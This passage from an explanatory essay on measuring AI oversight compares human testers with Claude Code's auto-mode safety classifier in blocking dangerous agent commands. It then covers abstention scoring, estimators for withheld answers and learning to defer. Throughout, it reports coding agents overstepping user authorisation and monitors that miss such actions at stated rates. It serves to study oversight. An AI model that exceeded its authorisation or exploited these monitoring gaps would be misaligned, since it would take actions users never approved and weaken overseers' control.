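A value above 3.84 would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation. (With few disagreements, analysts use an exact version of the test that calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly.) The 95% confidence interval for the lead is about 73 to 78 points. Treating the verdicts as two unrelated samples would give almost the same interval, so the main benefit of pairing here is that neither judge could have received easier commands.

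That interval assumes that the 1,053 pairs are independent. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the testers saw. If there were only twenty, each shown to about fifty people, the experiment would still be a large test of people, but it would test the classifier on only twenty commands, and the classifier's 937 blocks might be the same few judgements repeated.

Judging by the table, a person who reviewed every command the classifier allowed would block 6 of the 116 dangerous ones, raising the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. If a person had the final say on the 937 dangerous commands the classifier blocked, and behaved as the testers did, they would let 800 through. People would presumably be more careful if they knew the classifier had blocked a command, but the experiment didn't test this.

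Yan tested a related arrangement in one group of participants. A model allowed eight of the assistant's 18 actions and sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participants. They approved 46.1% of the overreach, so the system blocked only 53.9% of it despite detecting every case. Part of the loss may come from the reference standard, which counted a call to the airport to confirm a flight as overreach. 84% of the group approved this call, and many users might welcome it even though they hadn't asked for it.

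### Blocking over a session

Testers blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed the same.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and the difference between them may not be due to fatigue. The comparison is fair if the moment of the swap was random, because the groups should then be similar. If the moment depended on how testers worked, the late group may include more people who click quickly, because they get through more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose the moment.

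Testers may also have learned to expect harmless prompts, since someone who has seen 50 of them has some reason to think the next will be harmless too. Mixing in occasional test prompts might help with this expectation, whereas rest breaks would help only with tiredness.

Whatever the cause, a single figure for human accuracy is misleading here because accuracy depends on how many prompts people have already answered. If testers had seen the command earlier on average, the overall figure would probably have exceeded 13.6%. But even the early rate of 17% is far below the classifier's, so fatigue accounts for only a small part of the gap.

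### What the experiment leaves open

The testers were not working on their own code and had no files to lose, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. A developer with access to a company's production database has more reason to read the prompt. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. It is unclear which effect is larger.

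The published results also don't include how often testers blocked safe commands. That rate matters because a judge that blocked every command would catch all 1,053 dangerous ones but be useless. The classifier's 0.4% rate of false blocks was measured on different commands, from employees' sessions in March, and probably with an earlier version of the classifier. The testers' rate might be easy to supply, because they also answered ordinary prompts and the vendor may have recorded their answers.

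Anthropic designed the study, chose what to publish and sells the product. The announcement doesn't say who picked the dangerous commands or whether they knew the classifier's rules, which cover more than twenty kinds of action. Commands that closely match those rules would be unusually easy for the classifier. The choice of people also matters, but the announcement calls them professional testers in its text and developers in its chart caption.

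Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, accepted that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behaviour and that auto mode is the better option, but noted that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. These are reasonable conclusions. Modest changes in the testers' motivation would not close the 75-point gap, although it may be much smaller for developers working on systems they care about.

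### Test cases that people had already caught

Anthropic's earlier evidence was less favourable to auto mode. In March, it tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and the classifier missed 17% of them. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. People have a perfect score on the denied actions by construction, because those actions are in the set only because a person blocked them. The set is missing dangerous actions that an employee approved and nobody noticed. Anthropic didn't publish a human score on this set or say how many of the actions employees had denied, but readers could easily be misled if they compare the classifier's 17% miss rate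 with how they imagine a careful reviewer would do.

The August experiment shows how strong this effect can be. If the company had built a test set from only the 143 commands that testers blocked, people would have scored 100% and the classifier 95.8% (137 of 143). People would have led by four points instead of trailing by 75.

Adding cases flagged later reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If a later review found a random tenth of the 910 commands that testers approved, the set would hold 234 commands, of which people would have blocked 61% and the classifier about 93%. The human score would fall further as the review became more thorough, reaching 13.6% only when it found all 910. The classifier's score changes much less. It is also slightly too high, because the classifier tends to catch the same commands that people do.

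OpenAI's 99.1% approval rate has the opposite bias. Trębacz and colleagues measured it on actions that users had approved, which is reasonable for estimating how often the reviewer would obstruct users. But this method counts it as an error when the reviewer blocks a dangerous action that the user wrongly approved. On the 910 commands that Anthropic's testers approved, the classifier would agree with people only 12% of the time, because its 800 correct blocks would all count as errors. OpenAI used separate synthetic cases to measure safety.

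### Ambiguous requests

The experiment used clearly dangerous commands, but independent researchers have tested the classifier on harder ones, where the danger depends on what the user meant. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests, such as cancelling old jobs or deleting stale files, that didn't always make clear which jobs or files the agent could touch. Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded what the user had authorised. Many of these were file edits, which the classifier never checks. Among the actions the classifier did check, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. The researchers attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the harder workload.

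Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested a later version of the classifier on the same set of requests. It missed 13 of 24 unauthorised actions and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones. When the researchers resubmitted the same 24 actions, it missed 10 on one run and 16 on another, so a single verdict per command is a somewhat noisy measure of its behaviour.

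| Judge and cases | Unacceptable actions blocked | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| People, clearly dangerous commands | 13.6% | not published |
| People, simulated assistant | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Classifier, clearly dangerous commands | 89.0% | not published |
| Classifier, employees' sessions in March | 83% | 0.4% |
| Classifier, ambiguous requests (earlier version) | 29.7% | 31.9% |
| Classifier, ambiguous requests (later version) | 46% | 37% |

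People and the classifier both judged the clearly dangerous commands, but no other actions in this table received verdicts from both. Someone could therefore choose rows that support either judge. People blocked 59.6% of a simulated assistant's overreach and the classifier blocked 29.7% of unauthorised actions on ambiguous requests, but these were different actions, so comparing the two rates is no better than comparing rates from a routed log.

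Yang and colleagues' results give a specific reason to run a paired experiment on ambiguous requests. Across the three coding agents they tested, 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user might have wanted only their own files deleted but not said so. When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, Claude Code's misses on the same actions fell from 67% to 8%, and its false blocks fell from 42% to 2%. They again used McNemar's test, this time to compare the same judge with and without the added rules.

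Real users often know these unstated rules because they know what they meant. Anthropic's testers were working in somebody else's project and had little of this knowledge. Users might therefore do better than the classifier on ambiguous commands, but only if they read the prompt and it shows what the command will affect.

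## Models that abstain on different cases

Both judges gave verdicts on every oversight question and every dangerous command. An operator choosing between two models often has less evidence, because many models can decline to answer, which machine-learning researchers call a reject option. Each model's record then covers only the cases it answered, and two models rarely answer the same ones.

Suppose models A and B see the same 1,000 cases. A abstains on 30% of them and is right on 95% of the rest. B abstains on 5% and is right on 90% of the rest. If both had to answer every case, A would be right on 50% of the cases it abstained on, and B on 60%.

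| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answered, right | 665 | 855 |
| Answered, wrong | 35 | 95 |
| Abstained, would have been right | 150 | 30 |
| Abstained, would have been wrong | 150 | 20 |
| Accuracy on answered cases | 95% | 90% |
| Accuracy on all cases | 81.5% | 88.5% |

A leads by five points on the cases each model answered, but B leads by seven points on all cases. An evaluator normally sees only the first two rows and the number of abstentions. Given only those figures, A's overall accuracy could be anywhere from 66.5% to 96.5%, and B's from 85.5% to 90.5%.

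### A price for each abstention

C. K. Chow, who studied machines for recognising printed characters in the 1950s, gave every rejection, or abstention, a fixed penalty. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević, 2015) uses a simple version in which the penalty is 1 for an error, ρ (between 0 and 1) for a rejection and 0 for a right answer. If the model's confidence scores are accurate, abstaining whenever the chance of an error is above ρ gives the lowest expected penalty. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive the same rule for their escalation threshold.

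On the 1,000 cases, A's total penalty is 35 + 300ρ and B's is 95 + 50ρ. These are equal when ρ is 0.24, so A is better if an abstention is penalized less than about a quarter as much as an error, and B is better if it is penalized more. This calculation doesn't use the hidden answers. A model scores better on Chow's measure if it abstains when an error is likely enough to justify the penalty for abstaining, so people who disagree about that penalty can disagree about which model is better.

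Condessa and colleagues identify three situations in which two systems can be ranked without deciding how bad a rejection is relative to an error. If both reject the same number of cases, the one with fewer errors is better. If both give the same number of right answers, the one that rejects more is better, because it makes fewer errors. If both give the same number of wrong answers, the one that rejects less is better. A and B differ on all three counts.

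Some benchmarks set ρ through their scoring rules. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked models 6,000 factual questions and gave one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for an abstention. Compared with a right answer, an error loses two points and an abstention loses one, so ρ is 0.5. On their scale from −100 to 100, A would score 63 and B would score 76. The questions were so hard that only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth.

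The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it abstained on. This rewards abstaining instead of guessing. The rate would be 10.4% for A and 65.5% for B. But *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that a model can lower such a rate by withholding answers at random, without improving any of its decisions. If B withheld a random half of its answers, its rate would fall to 8.3%, below A's.

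The choice of measure also affects which current model ranks first. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a leaderboard covering models from autumn 2026, ranks Claude Fable 5.1 first for accuracy (68%), Gemini 4 Carbon first on the combined score (54, against 46 for Fable 5.1) and Gemini 4 Argon first for lowest hallucination rate. If the combined score still uses the 2025 formula, Fable 5.1 was wrong on about 22% of questions and left about 10% without a full answer, while Gemini 4 Carbon was wrong on at most 12% and left at least 22% without one. The two models therefore differ in much the same way as B and A.

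A single price also treats all errors as equally serious. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, give each question its own cost L for a wrong answer, one point for a right answer and a cost C for refusing a question that has an answer. If p is the chance of being right, answering is worth p − (1 − p)L on average and refusing is worth −C, so the model should answer when

p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L).

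With C set at 2, as in the main tests, a model should answer only if it is at least 40% confident when the penalty for an error is 4, and at least 86% confident when the penalty is 20. Language models rated how serious each error would be, so the penalties are uncertain.

### Averaging over thresholds

Another approach is to compare the models at the same coverage. If B also abstained on its 250 least confident answers, it would answer 700 cases, as A does. It would match A's 5% error rate if 60 of its 95 errors were among those 250 answers. That depends on how well B's confidence scores identify its errors, which can't be determined from its accuracy at a single threshold.

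A risk-coverage curve extends this comparison to every threshold. An evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident and plots the error rate among the top 1%, the top 2% and so on, up to all of them. The area under the curve, or AURC, averages those error rates. For N answers it is

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N,

where R_i is the error rate among the i most confident answers. A lower area is better. It rewards a model for making few errors and for being least confident about the ones it makes.

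The trouble is that the most confident answer counts in every one of these averages, and in the first it is the only answer. A single confident error can therefore outweigh several others. Take two models with ten answers each:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the errors, most confident first | 1 and 10 | 4, 5 and 6 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.43 |
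| AURC (lower is better) | 0.303 | 0.259 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.11 | 0.18 |

X is more accurate and its confidence scores better separate right answers from wrong ones, yet Y has the better AURC. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, found the same kind of reversal on a standard set of photographs. It was caused by a few confident errors, many of them on photographs that were ambiguous or mislabeled.

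Their correction, the AUGRC in the last row, divides the number of errors among the i most confident answers by N instead of i. The result is the share of all cases that the system answers wrongly, averaged over every threshold. An error therefore counts steadily less the less confident the answer was. Using the AUGRC changed the top three of 13 confidence methods on five of six datasets.

Other corrections are meant to separate the quality of the confidence scores from the model's accuracy, because the ordinary area depends heavily on how many errors the model makes. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) rescales the area so that 0 means a perfect ordering and 1 a random one, which mainly rewards good confidence scores. Traub and colleagues object that rescaling keeps the original weights, so confident errors still have too much influence.

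None of these areas reflects how serious an error is. Two models that make errors at the same positions get the same area, even if one gets algebra exercises wrong and the other gets drug doses wrong. Lei and colleagues therefore compute an area from the seriousness of an error on each question.

All the area measures need the model's answer and confidence on every case, including those it would normally decline. A developer testing its own model has this data, but a customer who sees only the answers a finished product gives has just one point on the curve.

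### Credit for rejecting errors

Condessa and colleagues define "classification quality" as the share of cases that a model either answers correctly or rejects when it would have been wrong. It is 81.5% for A (665 + 150) and 87.5% for B (855 + 20). Under the interpretation in *Robust hyperspectral image classification with rejection fields* (2015), B makes as many correct decisions as a model that never rejects a case and is right 87.5% of the time.

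They also propose "rejection quality", which divides the odds of an error among rejected cases by the odds among all cases. A higher score means the model's errors are more concentrated in the cases it rejects. A scores about 4.4 and B about 5.1.

Classification quality is useful to a designer who wants to know whether a model abstains for good reason, but it can mislead someone who may need the withheld answers. Choe and colleagues give an example with two models that answer the same 60 of 100 cases. Both models answer every case in the easy half correctly. They abstain on 80% of the hard half, where the first model's answers, including those it withholds, are right 80% of the time and the second's 60%. The first model is more accurate across all 100 cases (90% against 80%) but has lower classification quality (66% against 72%) because more of the answers it withheld were right.

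Choe and colleagues suggest a variant for systems that pass rejected cases to a person. For each of these cases, it takes the person's score minus the model's. The average of these differences is the effect on the escalated.

### Abstentions as missing data

Choe and colleagues define a model's "counterfactual score" as its expected score if it couldn't abstain. When each answer is scored only as right or wrong, this is the model's accuracy over all cases, which is 81.5% for A and 88.5% for B.

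In one example, a company offers a free image-recognition service that sometimes abstains and a paid version that always answers, and a customer wants to judge the paid version from the free one. In another, a partly self-driving car alerts the driver when it is unsure, but the driver isn't paying attention, so the answer the car withheld matters a great deal.

Their method treats an abstention like a missing reply in a survey. Let R be 1 if the model abstains and 0 if it answers. Let S be the score its answer would get, which the evaluator sees only when R is 0. The evaluator can estimate the average of S over all cases if two conditions hold.

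The scores must be missing at random, meaning that among cases with the same input, the answers the model withholds are no better or worse on average than those it gives. Independent test data ensures this in this setting, but the condition can fail if the model's training data included the test labels.

The other condition is positivity, which here means that the model must have some chance of answering every kind of case. If it always abstains on blurred photographs, its record would look the same whether it would have been right on all of them or none. Collecting more cases doesn't help, because the model will abstain on the new blurred photographs too. Statisticians call its accuracy on such cases unidentifiable. If A always abstains on the same 30% of cases, and the evaluator can assume nothing about its answers there, its overall accuracy could still be anywhere from 66.5% to 96.5%,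 no matter how many cases are collected.

### Estimating the hidden score

Suppose a model abstains partly at random, answering 90% of 600 easy cases and 20% of 400 hard ones. If it answered every case, it would be right on 95% of the easy cases and 60% of the hard ones, or 81% overall. In the log, it answers 540 easy cases and gets 513 right, and answers 80 hard cases and gets 48 right. Its accuracy on answered cases is 90.5%, which overstates its accuracy on all cases by nearly ten points.

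Inverse probability weighting corrects this by counting each answer 1/p times, where p is the share of similar cases that the model answers. The model answers 20% of hard cases, so each hard answer counts five times. It answers 90% of easy cases, so each easy answer counts 1/0.9 times. The weighted number of right answers is 513/0.9 + 48/0.2 = 570 + 240 = 810, which gives the correct accuracy of 81%.

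In general, let a(X) be the chance that the model answers a case with input X. The estimate is the average over all n cases of

(1 − R) × S / a(X).

An abstention contributes zero, and an answered case contributes its score divided by a(X). Because a case is answered only a fraction a(X) of the time, its average contribution equals its score. This step relies on both conditions. If the answered cases were easier than other cases with the same input, their scores would not represent the rest. If a(X) were zero, the evaluator would have to divide by zero.

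The estimate is also unstable when the model has only a small chance of answering a case. If the model answered only 1% of the hard cases, the log would contain about four of its answers to them, each counted 100 times. One more wrong answer among these would lower the estimate by ten points.

Another method is to predict the missing scores. The evaluator fits a model to the answered cases, uses it to predict the score m(X) for every case, and averages the predictions. This "plug-in" estimate varies less from sample to sample, but it is wrong whenever the predictions are wrong on average.

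The doubly robust estimator combines the two methods. It starts with the predicted score for every case, then uses the answered cases to correct the predictions. It is the average of

m(X) + (1 − R) × (S − m(X)) / a(X).

Suppose the evaluator wrongly predicts 90% accuracy on hard cases. The plug-in estimate is then (570 + 360) / 1,000, or 93%. But the model answered 80 of the hard cases and got 48 right, 24 fewer than the 72 the evaluator expected. Multiplying this shortfall by five removes 120 right answers from the total and brings the estimate back to 81%.

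Now suppose the predictions are right, but the evaluator thinks the model answers 40% of hard cases when it actually answers 20%. Weighting alone gives 69%. The doubly robust estimate stays at 81%, because there is no shortfall for the wrong weight to multiply.

| Chance of answering a hard case (true value 20%) | Predicted accuracy on hard cases (true value 60%) | Plug-in | Weighting | Doubly robust |
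|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| 20% | 90% | 93% | 81% | 81% |
| 40% | 60% | 81% | 69% | 81% |
| 40% | 90% | 93% | 69% | 87% |

If both inputs are wrong, the doubly robust estimate is wrong. Its error depends on the product of the two inputs' errors, so it shrinks quickly as either input improves. To compare two models, the evaluator estimates each model's score this way and subtracts one from the other.

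### How the estimators performed

Choe and colleagues tested the three estimators on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. In each run, two models sorted 2,000 points in a square into two classes. Each model abstained 80% of the time near its own dividing line and 20% of the time elsewhere. On the cases they answered, the better model scored 0.86 and the other scored 0.81. Without abstentions, the scores would have been 0.86 and 0.74, so abstaining hid more than half of the difference.

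A valid 95% confidence interval should miss the true difference in about 5% of runs. The table gives the share of 1,000 runs in which each interval missed, with its average width in brackets. The "super learner" combines several prediction methods.

| Method for estimating a(X) and m(X) | Plug-in | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models | 100% (0.00) | 76% (0.09) | 100% (0.04) |
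| Random forest | 64% (0.02) | 14% (0.13) | 5% (0.07) |
| Super learner | 91% (0.01) | 3% (0.12) | 5% (0.06) |

With flexible methods, the doubly robust intervals were reliable and about half as wide as those from weighting, but with linear models they never contained the true value. A linear model can't represent abstention in a band across the middle of the square, so both inputs to the estimator were wrong, and double robustness only helps when at least one is right.

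They then compared image classifiers on 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-100, a standard dataset with 100 categories. They had the hidden answers, so they could check the results. They used a version of the Brier score, which rewards accurate probabilities. In this version, higher values are better.

| Comparison | True difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same classifier, fixed thresholds of 0.8 and 0.5 | 0 | −0.005 to 0.018 |
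| Same classifier, two random abstention rules | 0 | −0.014 to 0.008 |
| Different classifiers, same random rule | −0.029 | −0.051 to −0.028 |

All three intervals contain the true difference, though the last one barely does. In the first comparison, the stricter threshold raised the score on answered photographs by 0.06 and cut coverage by 20 points, so an evaluator who compared only those scores would have seen a difference between two identical classifiers.

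That first result supports the method less strongly than it appears to, because fixed thresholds violate positivity and so a correct answer wasn't guaranteed. Choe and colleagues attribute the success to a kind of luck, in that the looser rule abstained only where the stricter one did and the average scores on the abstentions were similar (0.604 and 0.576).

### Routers that leave nothing to chance

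One objection to these estimators is that most real routers are deterministic. With a threshold of 0.8, the model by design never decides a case with a score of 0.7. The estimators would then fail on the cases that matter most.

Choe and colleagues accept this, and argue that regulators or auditors may have to require some randomness by making vendors reveal the hidden answer in at least an agreed fraction of abstentions. They worry that vendors could otherwise use abstention to limit their liability. As an example, they cite a US investigation that found 16 incidents in which Tesla's Autopilot handed control to the driver seconds before a crash.

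A hospital could limit the proposal's risk by recording the answer the model would have given for a scan and still having a radiologist decide. Random answers that reach patients or customers would be much harder to justify, because they would occur in the cases where the model is most likely to be wrong.

Operators may also need to reveal a large, randomly chosen fraction of the hidden answers. In the simulation, the doubly robust intervals began to miss the true value too often when the model's chance of answering fell below 20% in some regions. That figure is specific to the simulation, but it suggests that revealing one hidden answer in a thousand would seldom be enough. Operators who can't randomise could compare only the kinds of cases that the model sometimes answers, which leaves the others unmeasured, or compare cases just either side of a known threshold.

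### Language models escalate different cases

The same problem arises when language models decide for themselves what to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from four families on records of human decisions: whether guests kept or cancelled hotel bookings, whether lenders approved loans, whether readers found Wikipedia comments toxic, and which of two films a user preferred. (They analysed a fifth set, of moral dilemmas, separately.)

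In each test, the model read a case and made a prediction, then saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. Most prompts included a hint about how predictable the case was, such as that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The researchers varied the hint to measure how often each model escalated at different levels of accuracy. Most tests used 250 cases per condition. The researchers fitted a straight line to the results and defined the model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% escalation.

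| Family | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5-mini, 53% | GPT-5-nano, 91% |
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-9B, 56% | Qwen3.5-397B, 81% |
| Mistral | Mistral Small 24B, 85% | Mixtral 8x7B, over 100% |
| Llama | Llama 4 Maverick, 92% | Llama 3.3 70B, over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means the fitted line stays above 50% escalation even for perfectly predictable cases. The prompts in these tests didn't mention costs, so no threshold was wrong in itself.

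A simplified example shows how such differences affect the log. Suppose the cases fall into five groups of equal size, and three models share the same reviewers. Each model would be right on 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95% of the cases in the five groups, and the reviewers would be right on 70%, 75%, 80%, 85% and 90%. Each model escalates every group where its accuracy is below its threshold.

| Model's threshold | Share escalated | Model's logged accuracy | Reviewers' logged accuracy |
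|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 20% | 80% | 70% |
| 81% | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| 91% | 80% | 95% | 77.5% |

The three models are equally accurate and the reviewers never change, but both columns of logged accuracy rise with the threshold.

Models also differ in the kinds of cases on which they misjudge their own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated each model's confidence in its own accuracy from how often it escalated without a hint. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated confidence of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by 38 points on one type of loan application and overestimated it by 27 points on one type of Wikipedia comment. Its reviewers would therefore receive many loan applications that it could have handled, and would not receive many comments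 that it got wrong. Another model could escalate the same number of cases but select quite different ones.

Instructions and training also change which cases a model escalates. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that an error carried four times the penalty of an escalation, and allowed it more reasoning, the share of its escalation decisions that matched the policy with the lowest expected penalty rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. For Qwen3.5-9B, the share rose from 62.0% to 78.8%. Training Qwen3.5-9B to work out the expected penalty step by step raised it to almost 100%, including on the film data, which the researchers had left out of training. Without the hint that supplied an accuracy figure, the trained model invented one and chose correctly about 84% of the time.

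All of these tests involved yes-or-no decisions, and newer models may have different thresholds, but more recent work still finds large differences. Lei and colleagues gave 20 models the same 15,000 questions, half of which had no proper answer. The share that each model tried to answer ranged from 41% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 67% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Turning on extended reasoning raised the share for all four models tested with it, in one case from 50% to 69%, so changing a model's settings can change which cases reach a reviewer.

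Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, tested five small open-weight models on 320 invented healthcare episodes, 100 of which called for escalation. The models missed between 32% and 97% of these, even when prompted to watch for warning signs. Qwen3-1.7B answered 91% of them instead of escalating, while Llama-3.2-3B asked for clarification in 70%. When a warning sign appeared late in the episode, Qwen3.5-9B escalated 84% of the time and Qwen3-1.7B 5%. A clinician who saw only escalated cases would therefore see most of these emergencies with the first model and almost none with the second. One author wrote the labels and no clinician checked them, so the exact rates matter less than the differences between models.

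Choe and colleagues' estimators may not transfer easily to language models. These models' outputs often vary somewhat at random, as when Claude Code's classifier gave different verdicts on the same actions, and this could help with positivity. But the same randomness can break the other condition. If a model reasons badly on one attempt, it may be both more likely to answer wrongly and more uncertain, and so more likely to escalate. The withheld answers would then be worse than the given ones even for identical inputs, and weighting by input would not correct for this.

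DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's two-step design avoids the problem because the model makes a prediction before it decides whether to escalate. An operator who saves these predictions has the model's answer for every escalated case and doesn't need to estimate it. Scoring those answers still requires a reference standard that doesn't simply copy the reviewer's verdict.

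## Deferral by a known threshold

Most deferral systems score each case and escalate it if the score passes a fixed cut-off. This violates positivity, so the weighting and doubly robust estimators described above fail. But a known cut-off also helps, because the analyst knows exactly why each case was or wasn't escalated, and cases just either side of the cut-off should be nearly alike.

Learning to defer is the branch of machine learning that builds these systems. It trains a predictor, which answers cases, together with a router, which decides who answers. The aim is to minimise the errors of the human-model team instead of the predictor's own errors. Let G again be 1 if the router escalates a case and 0 if it doesn't. The system loss is the average over all cases of

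(1 − G) × (loss of the model's answer) + G × (loss of the person's answer) + G × c,

where c is the cost of asking a person. In the simplest version, a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0.

Madras and colleagues introduced this approach. They replaced Chow's fixed penalty for each abstention with the loss incurred by the person who takes over, and showed that Chow's method is the special case in which that person does equally well on every case. A model trained with the new loss can learn to keep a low-confidence case if the person would probably do worse.

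The system loss is hard to minimise directly because it counts errors, so a small change to the model usually leaves it unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a smooth substitute that leads to the same decisions, given enough data and a flexible enough model. They treat "escalate" as one more possible answer. For each training case, the substitute loss is

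−log p(correct answer) − H × log p(escalate),

where p is the probability the system gives to each option and H is 1 if the person got the case right and 0 otherwise. Suppose three answers have a 60%, 30% and 10% chance of being correct, and the person has a 75% chance of being right. The loss is lowest when the system gives the three answers probabilities of 34%, 17% and 6% and gives "escalate" 43%. Escalating is then the most probable option, as it should be, because 75% is higher than 60%.

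Mozannar and Sontag also show why the predictor and router should learn together. In their example, a population has two groups, and the expert classifies the larger one perfectly. The model can only separate the classes with a straight line. If it learns alone from both groups, its line will probably fit neither well. Learning with the router lets it leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one well.

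A jointly trained model may therefore do badly on the escalated cases, because its training put little weight on them. Comparing it with people on those cases describes that system fairly, but a model trained to work alone might do much better. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) studies the alternative of keeping the model fixed and training only the router, which is attractive when retraining a large model would cost too much. The comparison is then easier to interpret, because the model would be the same without escalation.

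### What team accuracy hides

If asking a person adds nothing to the system loss, the loss is the share of cases the team gets wrong. According to *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025), most research on learning to defer makes this assumption. Minimising the loss then means maximising team accuracy, so researchers naturally compared finished systems by team accuracy too.

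Team accuracy is a sensible way to rank systems on the same cases when the number of reviews doesn't matter. But it doesn't show what people contributed, and even a known gain over the model is ambiguous. A three-point gain could come from people being three points more accurate than the model on every case, or 30 points more accurate on a tenth of them. The first would need ten times as many reviews.

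Palomba and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the effect of escalation on the escalated cases. The method depends on whether the analyst can see what the model would have answered for them.

### When the model's answers are available

If a platform also runs its moderation model on the escalated posts, it has both potential outcomes for each of them and can calculate the effect on the escalated directly.

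A simple identity links this effect to the gain in team accuracy. In the first worked example, people were right on 150 escalated cases and the model would have been right on 120. The 760 right answers on retained cases cancel when the model's total is subtracted from the pipeline's:

(760 + 150) − (760 + 120) = 30.

Dividing these 30 extra right answers by all 1,000 cases gives the pipeline's gain, which is 3 points. Dividing them by the 200 escalated cases gives the effect on the escalated, which is 15 points. So

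gain = share escalated × effect on the escalated = 0.2 × 15 points = 3 points.

The cancellation works for any pipeline in which escalating some cases does not change the answers to the rest. A reader can calculate the effect from team accuracy, the accuracy of the model alone and the share of cases escalated, using the equation given by Palomba and colleagues. They argue that team accuracy cannot reveal the effect, but that is true only when it is used without the other two figures.

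They tested seven deferral systems on five datasets. The simplest system escalates a case when the model is unsure. Another also predicts whether the person will be right and compares that prediction with the model's confidence. The other five take the person's performance into account while training the model. One dataset is synthetic, with some cases that suit people and others that suit the model. The tasks in the other four are to classify a photograph (CIFAR-10H), decide whether a text contains hate speech or offensive language, decide whether a galaxy looks smooth (Galaxy Zoo), and decide whether a chest X-ray shows a type of lung opacity.

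The table gives results for the most accurate system on each dataset when the model keeps about 90% of cases.

| Dataset | People alone | Model alone | Team | Effect on the escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 77.2% | 68.9% | 73.2% | about 40 points |
| CIFAR-10H | 95.8% | 93.9% | 96.5% | about 27 points |
| Hate speech | 90.8% | 87.8% | 90.8% | 29.5 points |
| Galaxy Zoo | 74.3% | 84.3% | 85.3% | 9.6 points |
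| Chest X-rays | 87.1% | 83.2% | 85.0% | 17.9 points |

On hate speech, people were 29.5 points more accurate than the model on the escalated texts but only three points more accurate on all texts. People and the model together matched the accuracy of people working alone, with people judging only about a tenth of the texts.

The threshold with the largest effect is not necessarily the best one. The next table shows how the hate speech system performs as it escalates more texts. The last column shows roughly how much more accurate people are than the model on each additional tenth of the texts escalated, calculated from the change in team accuracy.

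| Coverage | Effect on all escalated texts | Team accuracy | Human lead on the tenth just added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29.5 points | 90.8% | 30 points |
| 80% | 23.2 points | 92.3% | 15 points |
| 70% | 17.2 points | 93.0% | 7 points |
| 60% | 12.4 points | 92.8% | −2 points |

At 60% coverage, people are still clearly more accurate than the model on the escalated texts overall, but the model is slightly more accurate on the last texts added. The best threshold is therefore where people's advantage on the next text falls to zero, or to the cost of a review if reviews are costly. Soen and colleagues give the second rule for a fixed model.

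The effect can be even more misleading when used to choose between systems. On the X-rays, a jointly trained system called asymmetric softmax had an effect of 88.7 points at a target coverage of 80%, the largest overall effect in the study. The effect was this large partly because the model was so poor. It was right on only 51.2% of all X-rays, and the team was right on 63.2%. Pugnana and colleagues note that deferral training often leaves models underfitted, which may have happened here. The system that compared the model's confidence with the person's had a smaller effect, 27.1 points, but a team accuracy of 89.9%.

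### Significance and subgroups

Palomba and colleagues planned 665 tests across their datasets, systems and coverage levels. If no system had any effect, about 33 tests would still have p-values below the usual 5% threshold by chance. They used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, and so required a p-value below about 0.000075.

In the Galaxy Zoo data, team accuracy rose from 84.3% to 85.3% at 90% coverage. The effect on the escalated galaxies was 9.6 points, with a p-value of 0.036, and was not significant after the correction. The paper concludes that deferral would not improve on full automation, but the evidence doesn't support such a confident conclusion. The test escalated only about 200 galaxies, and the p-value implies a 95% interval, before the correction, from about 1 to 19 points. The data are compatible with a worthwhile improvement or almost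 none.

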